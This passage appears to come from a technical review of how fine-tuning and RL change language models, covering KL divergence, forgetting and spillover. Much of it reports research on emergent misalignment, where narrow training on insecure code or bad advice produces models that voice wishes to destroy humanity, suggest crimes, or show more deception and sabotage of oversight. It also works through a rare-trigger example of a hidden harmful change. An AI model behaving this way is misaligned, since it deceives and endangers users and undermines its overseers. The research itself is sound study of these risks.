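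Suppose training has to raise the output by 10%. From (1, 1), the smallest update that does this adds about 0.05 to each weight, a relative norm of about 5%. From (10, 0.1), adding 0.01 to w₂ is enough, a relative norm of 0.1%. Both updates change the output by the same amount, but the second has a relative norm about 50 times smaller.

Rescaling can also reverse which of two updates is larger. From (1, 1), adding 0.1 to w₁ is a smaller update than adding 0.2 to w₂. In the rescaled network, the same two changes in behaviour require adding 1 to w₁ and 0.02 to w₂ respectively, so the first update is now the larger one.

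Language models can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying an attention layer's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The rotations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not reveal this problem because they moved the changes to different entries but preserved lengths. Training usually pulls all weights slightly towards zero, which tends to keep such pairs of matrices balanced, so real checkpoints are rarely as lopsided as (10, 0.1). But the balanced and lopsided versions behave identically, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to treat the balanced one as correct for measuring distance.

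### From weights to probabilities

KL divergence does not have this problem because it compares only outputs. For small updates, a formula connects it to the weights.

Let g be the gradient of log π(y|x), which lists the derivatives of a response's log-probability with respect to every weight, and let H be the table of second derivatives. If the weights move by Δ, the log-probability changes by about

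g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The KL divergence from the original model to the new one is minus the average of this change over responses from the original model. Probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of g zero, so the first term drops out. For the same reason, the average of H is minus the average of ggᵀ. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[ggᵀ].

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the model's probabilities respond when the weights move in a given direction. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the original and updated models is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, which equals ½E[(g·Δ)²], where g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights. Since g·Δ is approximately the change in log-probability, the KL divergence is about half the average squared change. If log-probabilities typically shift by 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.005.

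For a model with a single weight θ that answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the Fisher information F is p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, F is 0.25, and raising θ by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00125 between the old and new output distributions. When p is 0.99, F is about 0.01, and the same step gives a KL divergence of only about 0.00005.

F also corrects for rescaling. At (10, 0.1) in the ReLU example, the output is 10 times as sensitive to w₂ as at (1, 1), so F's entry for w₂ is 100 times as large. The equivalent step in w₂ is a tenth as long, so its square is a hundredth as large and the KL divergence stays the same.

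The formula uses only the derivatives at the starting weights, so it can fail when the linear approximation fails. F is also an average over prompts, so an update can have a small KL divergence on math problems and a large one on medical questions.

### What a limit on KL implies for the weights

Zhu and colleagues use this relation to explain why RL moves the weights so little. If the KL divergence of one training step is at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction the update can move, then

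μ‖Δ‖² ≤ ΔᵀFΔ ≈ 2KL ≤ 2K, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

For a given K, the limit on the step's length depends heavily on the floor μ. With K = 0.0001, a step can be at most 0.014 long if μ is 1, but 14 long if μ is 0.000001. If μ is zero, there is no limit. This can happen in the ReLU network, where raising w₁ while lowering w₂ to keep their product constant moves the weights without changing any output.

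This condition fits awkwardly with the rest of Zhu and colleagues' theory, which holds that RL steers its updates into directions of low curvature, where μ is small and the bound is weak. They use the principal weights as a stand-in for curvature instead of measuring it, which they say would take too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. The bound also covers only one step, so the limit on the total distance over 1,000 steps is 1,000 times as large.

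The argument from small changes depends on the opposite guarantee, that a small change in the weights has little effect on outputs. This requires an upper bound on curvature instead of a lower one. If F is at most λ in every direction, the KL divergence is at most about ½λ‖Δ‖². Pretraining may raise this bound. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained for too long sit in more sharply curved regions of the loss and are more likely to lose old features in fine-tuning.

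### What predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare the two views most directly in *RL's Razor*. They studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained many models with SFT and with RL under different settings, with no KL penalty in the RL runs. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, instruction following and programming.

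The RL models learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT models that reached similar accuracy on the new tasks lost much more on the old ones, and the loss was largest when the new task was math.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs than they could afford with language models, so they built a small image classifier. It first learned to label both digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could reach full accuracy in many ways. With about 500 trained networks and intermediate checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures:

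| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between output distributions) | 0.80 |
| Weight change weighted by F | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activity (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Forward KL averages over the original model's answers, and reverse KL averages over the trained model's. They agree for small changes but not for large ones. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the divergence of 0.37 was the reverse KL, and the forward KL is 0.51. (Sparsity has no score because it disappeared in 32-bit training.)

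In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the imperfect fit partly to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. The scores for weight measures come only from the image classifier, so they don't establish that KL predicts forgetting better than weight distance does in language models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved during fine-tuning of language models, in absolute and relative terms and with three norms. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't.

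The score for weight change weighted by F is surprisingly low. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated F on inputs from the old task, so half the square of this weighted distance should approximate the KL divergence on that task, where the forgetting happens. Either the updates were too large for the approximation, or the estimate of F was too crude, perhaps because it kept only the diagonal, which is a common shortcut. If the updates were too large, derivatives at the starting weights could not describe the side effects even in a three-layer network.

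A higher learning rate can increase both KL and forgetting, so a high R² does not prove that KL causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the target of training directly. For each image, they found the fully correct label distribution closest in KL to the original network's, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. The resulting network forgot even less than the RL-trained ones. In a second test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Both tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm that produced it, although they used only the image classifier.

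They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

### Why training on a model's own answers might keep it close

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly half the time, giving correct answer A with probability 0.3 and correct answer B with probability 0.2. If training eliminates the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their original proportions, A rises to 0.6 and B to 0.4, and the reverse KL from the original model is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that perfectly imitates a teacher that always writes B is also always correct, but its reverse KL is log 5, or about 1.61.

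Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first option is always the closest. Let S be the set of correct answers and p the original model. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p(·|S)) − log p(S).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first term is zero only when q keeps the original proportions. RL with a right-or-wrong reward pushes the model towards these proportions at every step because it reweights answers the model already gives, whereas SFT pushes it towards whatever the teacher wrote.

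They also prove that repeated steps of this kind end at the closest fully correct policy, but only for a class of models with a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. The proof concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was the better predictor. Forward KL is infinite if the trained model never gives a wrong answer but the original sometimes did. Real models never give wrong answers exactly zero probability, but forward KL still depends heavily on how thoroughly training suppresses the old mistakes.

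An experiment with four training methods on the chemistry task supports the on-policy explanation. Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, so either feature could explain the difference between the two methods. A version of RL that did not use wrong answers behaved like ordinary RL. SimPO, which learned from wrong answers written by another model, behaved like SFT.

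### Learning rates and other disputes

Later work has also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, mostly regardless of whether training included a KL penalty. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that forgetting returned when SFT replaced RL in training robot models on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting also seems to depend on how closely the teacher model matches the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

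However, one of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the theory. They ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. These answers keep the original proportions, so by the proof above, training on them should lead to the closest fully correct policy. The models still forgot much more than RL models with similar gains. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) substantially reduced the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample pushes the model past the proportions in that sample and towards the particular answers it contains. Measuring the KL divergence of these models would help to show whether the law fails here or only the explanation of why RL follows it.

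The learning rate may explain much of the gap. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two settings, and the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. When they chose settings for both gain and retention, SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on old tasks. An on-policy method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the demonstration, gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

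In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to imitate larger ones, varying only the source of the training text, the learning rate and the direction of KL in the training objective. Average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. Training on the student's own text did not consistently protect against these losses, and it did not make the updates sparser. This was distillation rather than RL, but it is close to the controlled comparison of text sources that the early studies of sparsity lacked.

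These results weaken the claim that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They do not refute the law about KL, because neither study tested it and a lower learning rate may also keep a model closer to its original outputs.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence against KL as a predictor of forgetting. Their RL model kept more of its old abilities than their SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the original. They suggest that RL preserved more of the attention heads the original model relied on. But they studied one model with 3 billion weights, started RL from the SFT model, and measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that KL tracked forgetting in models trained by random changes to the weights, but not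 in models trained with GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty, which may have left too little variation for a pattern to appear.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless assumes the law and derives further claims about forgetting from it.

### Which change has to be small?

KL divergence can support the argument better than weight distance can, because it does not depend on how the network is parameterized and it predicts forgetting better where researchers have compared the two. Researchers can compute weight distance from two checkpoints alone, but to measure KL they also have to choose prompts and run the models on them, and the result applies only to those prompts.

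For those prompts, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2). If the average KL divergence on a set of questions is 0.02, accuracy on them can fall by at most 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound for old tasks, using the KL divergence on the old tasks' own inputs. According to the paper, a KL penalty on the current task protects an old one only if the two have sufficiently similar inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues' law, which predicts old-task performance from new-task KL, is supported only by experiments.

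An average can also hide a large change on rare inputs. Suppose post-training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 99.9% on the one prompt in 10,000 that contains a certain phrase, and leaves the model's behaviour on every other prompt unchanged. The KL divergence is about 6.9 on the affected prompts but only 0.0007 averaged over all prompts. A developer who estimated the average from 1,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of drawing none of the affected ones and therefore measuring a KL divergence of exactly zero.

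## Can a small change alter behaviour broadly?

Narrow training can change a model's answers on prompts that have nothing to do with the training data, even when the weights barely move.

### Why a local edit spreads

Awasthi and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a few examples must often cause spillover in the lazy regime. The linear case contains the main idea. Suppose each input has one output, and training has to change the outputs on a few examples by the amounts listed in r. If J stacks the derivatives for those examples, one row each, the update has to satisfy

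JΔθ = r.

Let σ be the largest singular value of J, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Then ‖r‖ ≤ σ‖Δθ‖, so the update must be at least ‖r‖/σ long.

Gradient descent moves only along combinations of the rows of J, which Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. To measure how much these directions matter elsewhere, choose a population of other inputs x and define the tangent-space overlap γ by

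γ² = min E[(J(x)·v)²],

where E averages over the population and v ranges over the unit-length directions in the tangent space. If γ is 0.5, every step of length 1 in the tangent space changes the other outputs by at least 0.5, as a root-mean-square average. For the update itself, this gives

E[(change in output)²] = E[(J(x)·Δθ)²] ≥ γ²‖Δθ‖² ≥ (γ/σ)²‖r‖².

Suppose a model has two weights, and the derivatives of its output with respect to them are (1, 0) on the trained input and (0.6, 0.8) on another input. To raise the first output by 1, gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0), which also raises the second output by 0.6. If the derivatives were 100 times larger, (100, 0) and (60, 80), the weights would only need to change by (0.01, 0), which is 100 times less. The second output would still rise by 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, because γ and σ would both have grown by a factor of 100.

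With the original derivatives, the update (1, −0.75) would avoid the spillover, because it raises the first output by 1 and the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But it is 25% longer than (1, 0), which spills over but is the smallest update that makes the edit. Gradient descent on the first input alone does not move the second weight, and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights would further discourage the longer update. Gradient descent does find the longer update if the training data also includes the second input with its old answer.

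The full theorem extends the linear argument to non-linear models that stay close enough to their linear approximation. It covers any differentiable model, however narrow, but assumes a squared-error loss, a starting error that is small relative to the curvature, and training examples whose derivatives are independent.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on having few training examples. The overlap γ describes the direction in the tangent space that least affects other outputs, so adding examples can lower γ but not raise it. Suppose we add a second trained input with derivatives (0, 1) and raise both trained outputs by 1. The update is now (1, 1), and the untrained output rises by 1.4, more than twice as much as before. Yet γ is zero, because a step along (0.8, −0.6) would not affect that output, so the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover.

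Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model is far outside this range, which requires the number of examples times the number of outputs to be much smaller than the number of weights. For 6,000 responses of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that product is 60 billion, nearly twice the number of weights in a 32-billion-weight model.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a network with a single attention layer. They pretrained each on 5,000 synthetic sequences from two populations, then changed the labels of a few examples from the first population and fine-tuned on those. With 32 edited examples, they varied how many directions the two populations shared. As this overlap increased from none to complete, the average squared change on the second population rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the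 attention model. Penalizing weight changes in the attention model kept the weights closer to their starting values, but the change on the second population stayed large when the overlap was large.

They also conclude that distance between inputs does not explain spillover, because spillover grew when they moved the second population further away. But this result was almost inevitable in the linear model, because they moved the population by making its inputs larger, and doubling an input doubles any change in its output.

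### Spillover that is absent at the start

A developer might hope to avoid all this by checking that the update doesn't overlap with whatever keeps the model safe. In a large model, there would probably be little overlap anyway. If safety depended on 1,000 directions among 7 billion weights, only about one seven-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in those directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance, because gradient descent does not move at random and its direction changes as it goes. A two-weight example shows the mechanism. Let the output on the new task be

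f = a(1 + b),

with both weights starting at zero, and suppose that b also controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. The derivatives of f are (1 + b, a), which is (1, 0) at the start. The first steps of training to raise f therefore leave b alone. But when a has grown to t, the derivative with respect to b is also t, and b starts to grow, reaching about t²/2. If the damage to refusals is proportional to b², it grows as t⁴. Training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

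Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least this fast early in training if safety depends strongly on a small set of directions, the first updates avoid those directions, and curvature then bends the path towards them. Their main proof also assumes the model starts perfectly aligned, though they say weaker assumptions are enough. They call the degradation inevitable under these conditions, but whether a particular model and task meet them is an empirical question.

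A linear approximation at the starting weights would predict no damage in this example. Staying in the lazy regime prevents this kind of spillover but not the kind Awasthi and colleagues describe, where the derivatives overlap from the beginning.

### Bad code, bad advice and bad behaviour

The best-known spillover in language models is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, note that the answers did not acknowledge the flaws. They report that GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and the more recent GPT-4.1 about 50%. These misaligned answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Models trained on secure answers to the same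 requests did not behave this way.

The 20% figure is probably too high as a measure of general behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing that the questions produced interesting answers. On the 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of data. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, using three random seeds. All the wrong datasets caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked how to make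 money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned too. They infer from the small amount of information in a reward that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. (A test with reward hacking on real coding tasks did not produce broad misalignment, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.)

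Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how far these runs moved the weights. Drake and Eberstadt worked with open models, and their main experiments used the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. They asked the eight original questions and counted the share of all responses that were both coherent and misaligned:

| Training data | Method | Misaligned | With harmless data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Rank-32 adapter | 3.4% | about 0.1% |
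| Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | about 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 22.1% | 1.0% |
| Risky financial advice | Full fine-tuning | 13.9% | not tested |
| Extreme sports advice | Full fine-tuning | 6.4% | not tested |

(The first three rows are for the chat version, and the last two average the chat and base versions.)

The effect persists on broader questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside the training topics and found that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

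However, harmless data is not always a clean control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some.

Data that few people would call harmful can also change a model's behaviour broadly. Training on archaic bird names, for example, gives a model a nineteenth-century persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which training on unpopular tastes in art and music made models misaligned. Broad changes can also be welcome. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training a model to be truthful improved its accuracy on topics the training didn't cover.

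### How common is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 adapters and two random seeds to fine-tune 12 open models, with up to 671 billion weights, on the insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

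Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code with both seeds. Three other models did so with only one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were also among the largest models, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect (r = 0.67).

Bad advice causes misalignment in models of many sizes, though insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in small ones. With medical data, the correlation with size was even stronger (0.90), but Drake and Eberstadt still found misalignment rates of about 24% after fully fine-tuning a model with only 7 billion weights on bad medical advice.

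### Do smaller updates have narrower effects?

The answer depends on how the developer keeps the update small. Stopping early often helped in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. By the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task. In GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not accessible, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

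The checkpoint figures may be somewhat optimistic. A checkpoint counted as safe if the secure and insecure models showed no statistically significant difference, and a test on 240 prompts can miss a small one. Early stopping also worked less well with medical data, where it avoided the problem in 67% of cases.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues are less hopeful. They trained several models on harmful advice and found that a lower learning rate, shorter training or stronger weight decay reduced bad advice on other topics mainly by weakening what the model learned about the topic it was trained on. The early-stopping result may differ because insecure code has little in common with the behaviour it spreads to, whereas bad medical advice already resembles bad advice on other topics.

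Limiting the rank gave a stranger result. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on the insecure code:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter had the broadest effect on behaviour. It changed the model's internal activations by 88 units on a fixed set of prompts. Full fine-tuning changed them by 154 units but caused almost no broad misalignment.

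Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that an adapter with little capacity can't hold a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has and that would be somewhat more likely to write such code. With more capacity, training can build the separate mechanism. The explanation fits the low rate of insecure code at rank 1, though that column is noisy. It also resembles the two-weight example, where the smallest weight change that made the edit also changed other answers.

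The trend with rank does not hold in every model. The same adapters caused little misalignment at any rank in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a model that processes images and text, where misalignment rose steadily with rank. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that, for harmful advice in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, rank hardly affected how much of the learned behaviour transferred to other topics.

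Drake and Eberstadt also tested the size of the update more directly. They fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on insecure code with increasing penalties on the distance from the starting weights. The strongest penalty removed the narrow skill, with insecure code falling from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. They conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its length. The test supports only part of this conclusion, because the model showed no broad misalignment even without the penalty. It shows that shrinking the update does not create broad misalignment, but not whether shrinking would remove it from a model that already has it.

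The clearest sign that size is not the main cause comes from an experiment that kept the training answers the same and changed only the reason the prompts gave for writing them. Using a technique known as inoculation, Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. Broad misalignment in the chat model fell from 4.75% to zero. Inoculation also weakened the narrow habit of writing insecure code when nobody asked for it, which fell from 27.8% to 9.7% of coherent code.

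### Sudden changes during training

Small adapters can also change abruptly. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that rank-1 adapters learn the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes this change as appearing both in the adapter's weights and in measurements of misalignment. If this is typical, early training steps could give little warning of misalignment.

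A product of two weights can behave like this without any sudden change in the data or the algorithm. Take the model f = ab, start both weights at 0.01, and train it with squared loss until f approaches 1. In the limit of tiny steps, the output p obeys

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p).

This equation gives an S-shaped curve. The output starts at 0.0001 and stays below 0.1 for 61% of the time it takes to reach 0.9. An adapter is also a product, and only a small part of A initially points in a useful direction, so a late, rapid rise is not surprising. Such a rise also clearly departs from lazy training, since κ is 5,000 when the output starts at 0.0001.

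How researchers count misaligned responses can exaggerate the jump. If a response counts as misaligned only when its alignment score falls below a threshold, a gradual decline in scores can look sudden when many responses cross the threshold together. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge this problem in their comparison of model sizes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the rotation in the weights is closely related to behaviour. It tracked a single adapter as training alternated between risky and safe advice. At each checkpoint, it measured the cosine between the direction to the adapter's position five steps earlier and the direction to its position five steps later. This cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the adapter turns back. It spiked at step 200, as in Turner and colleagues' work, but the misalignment scores showed no matching change. The cosine also had several peaks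 and troughs in each phase of training, so a single peak is poor evidence of a transition.

Other work finds that behaviour changes later than the weights do. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour shifted well after the gradient peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning. By Schreiber and Goldstein's account, the same researchers attributed only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour to alignment, with changes in style and persona coming first. A measure of the total shift would therefore mostly capture the changes that matter least for safety.

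### Same data, same score, different behaviour

Spillover is harder to forecast because repeated runs can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of a new output layer.

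On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only compares the words will predict that it does. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

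Later work, summarized in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the good and bad generalizers lie in separate basins of the loss, so training would have to pass through worse models to get from one group to the other. This is hard to reconcile with lazy training, where a convex loss has no separate basins.

The test scores themselves can also vary more than they did for McCoy and colleagues. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After removing the variation due to the particular test questions, it estimated a standard deviation across runs of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Nearly all of the apparent difference between good and bad runs of the smaller model came from the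 choice of test questions.

These experiments may overstate the problem for current models, because most post-training keeps the pretrained output layer and so has one less source of randomness. But seeds still matter for emergent misalignment. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned with one of Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds and not with the other, though its score moved in the same direction both times (by 2.06 and 0.99 points on a 10-point scale). One of Drake and Eberstadt's adapters, trained on insecure code with a different seed, gave too few misaligned answers for them to analyse. Their runs on bad medical advice were more consistent, with misalignment rates of 21.8 to 26.8% across three seeds. Perhaps seeds matter most when the training data only weakly favours the broad effect.

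### A shared direction behind the effect

A broad effect can still be predictable. If narrow training always strengthened the same internal feature, a theorist could describe many different outcomes with one number. Soligo and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers to get a "misalignment direction". Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

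Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of them interpretable. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did the same in four open models, and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by turning up single features.

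These interventions show that the features can cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning needs them to produce it, by blocking fine-tuning from using a small set of persona directions already in the model. After two passes through the data, misalignment was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking the same number of random directions made little difference.

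Not all datasets share a direction, though. The datasets in Soligo and colleagues' work had much in common, and Li and colleagues tried others. In the 32-billion-weight model Olmo-3.1, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Misalignment also fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code.

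Even unrelated directions can have a high similarity, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the highest similarity among the six pairs they compared was 0.27. Directions from the same data with different seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared set of directions, with each dataset using a largely separate direction.

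But the three advice models seem to misbehave in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured how much fine-tuning increased each model's preference for a fixed set of bad answers over good ones. Although the medical model had written the bad answers, the average increase on ten validation pairs was similar for all three models (0.290 for medical, 0.296 for financial and 0.290 for sports).

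Knowing the direction is also not enough to control the outcome. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona direction. When they removed the push after training, about 50% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24% after ordinary training. Pushing along random directions did not have this effect. They think training compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the persona, and that this shift remained when the push was removed.

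The direction seems to come from earlier training. Drake and Eberstadt could detect it in the base model, before any instruction tuning. Vetter and colleagues traced the features behind misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

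## Can the effects of fine-tuning be predicted before it is run?

Developers usually discover emergent misalignment by training a model and then testing it. To catch it before training, they would have to predict how a dataset will change the model. The best-understood calculation of this kind predicts the effect of only a single training step. Several cruder methods from 2026 try to predict the result of a whole run.

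### The effect of one step

Under squared loss, a step of gradient descent on one input moves the output on another input in proportion to the kernel value for the pair. Language models output probabilities and usually train with cross-entropy, which makes the rule slightly longer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the change in a model's log-probabilities on an input x, after one step on a training input x′, as

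Δ log π(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′),

where η is the learning rate. The other factors are easiest to explain from right to left:

- G(x′) is the error on the training example: the probability of each token minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.
- K(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel for the scores that the model turns into probabilities. It determines how a push on the scores at x′ moves the scores at x.
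- A(x) keeps the probabilities on x summing to 1. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's change.

Suppose a model has three possible tokens. At x′ it gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first is correct, so G is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). If η is 0.1 and K halves each entry of G, the scores at x change by 0.04, −0.035 and −0.005. If the probabilities at x are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 0.0085. Subtracting it gives log-probability changes of 0.0315, −0.0435 and −0.0135, so the first token's probability at x rises from 0.5 to about 0.516.

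For a whole response, the same calculation sums the contributions from every token position in the training text. The error is proportional to η², so the rule is accurate for a small enough step of plain gradient descent (Adam needs a different kernel). Each step changes all three factors, so forecasting a long run requires either recalculating them as training proceeds, which amounts to doing the run, or assuming that K stays fixed, which is a poor approximation for many tasks.

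### Why preferred answers lose probability

Ren and Sutherland used the rule to predict which kinds of response would become more or less likely during training. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples and measured the probabilities of various responses every 25 steps.

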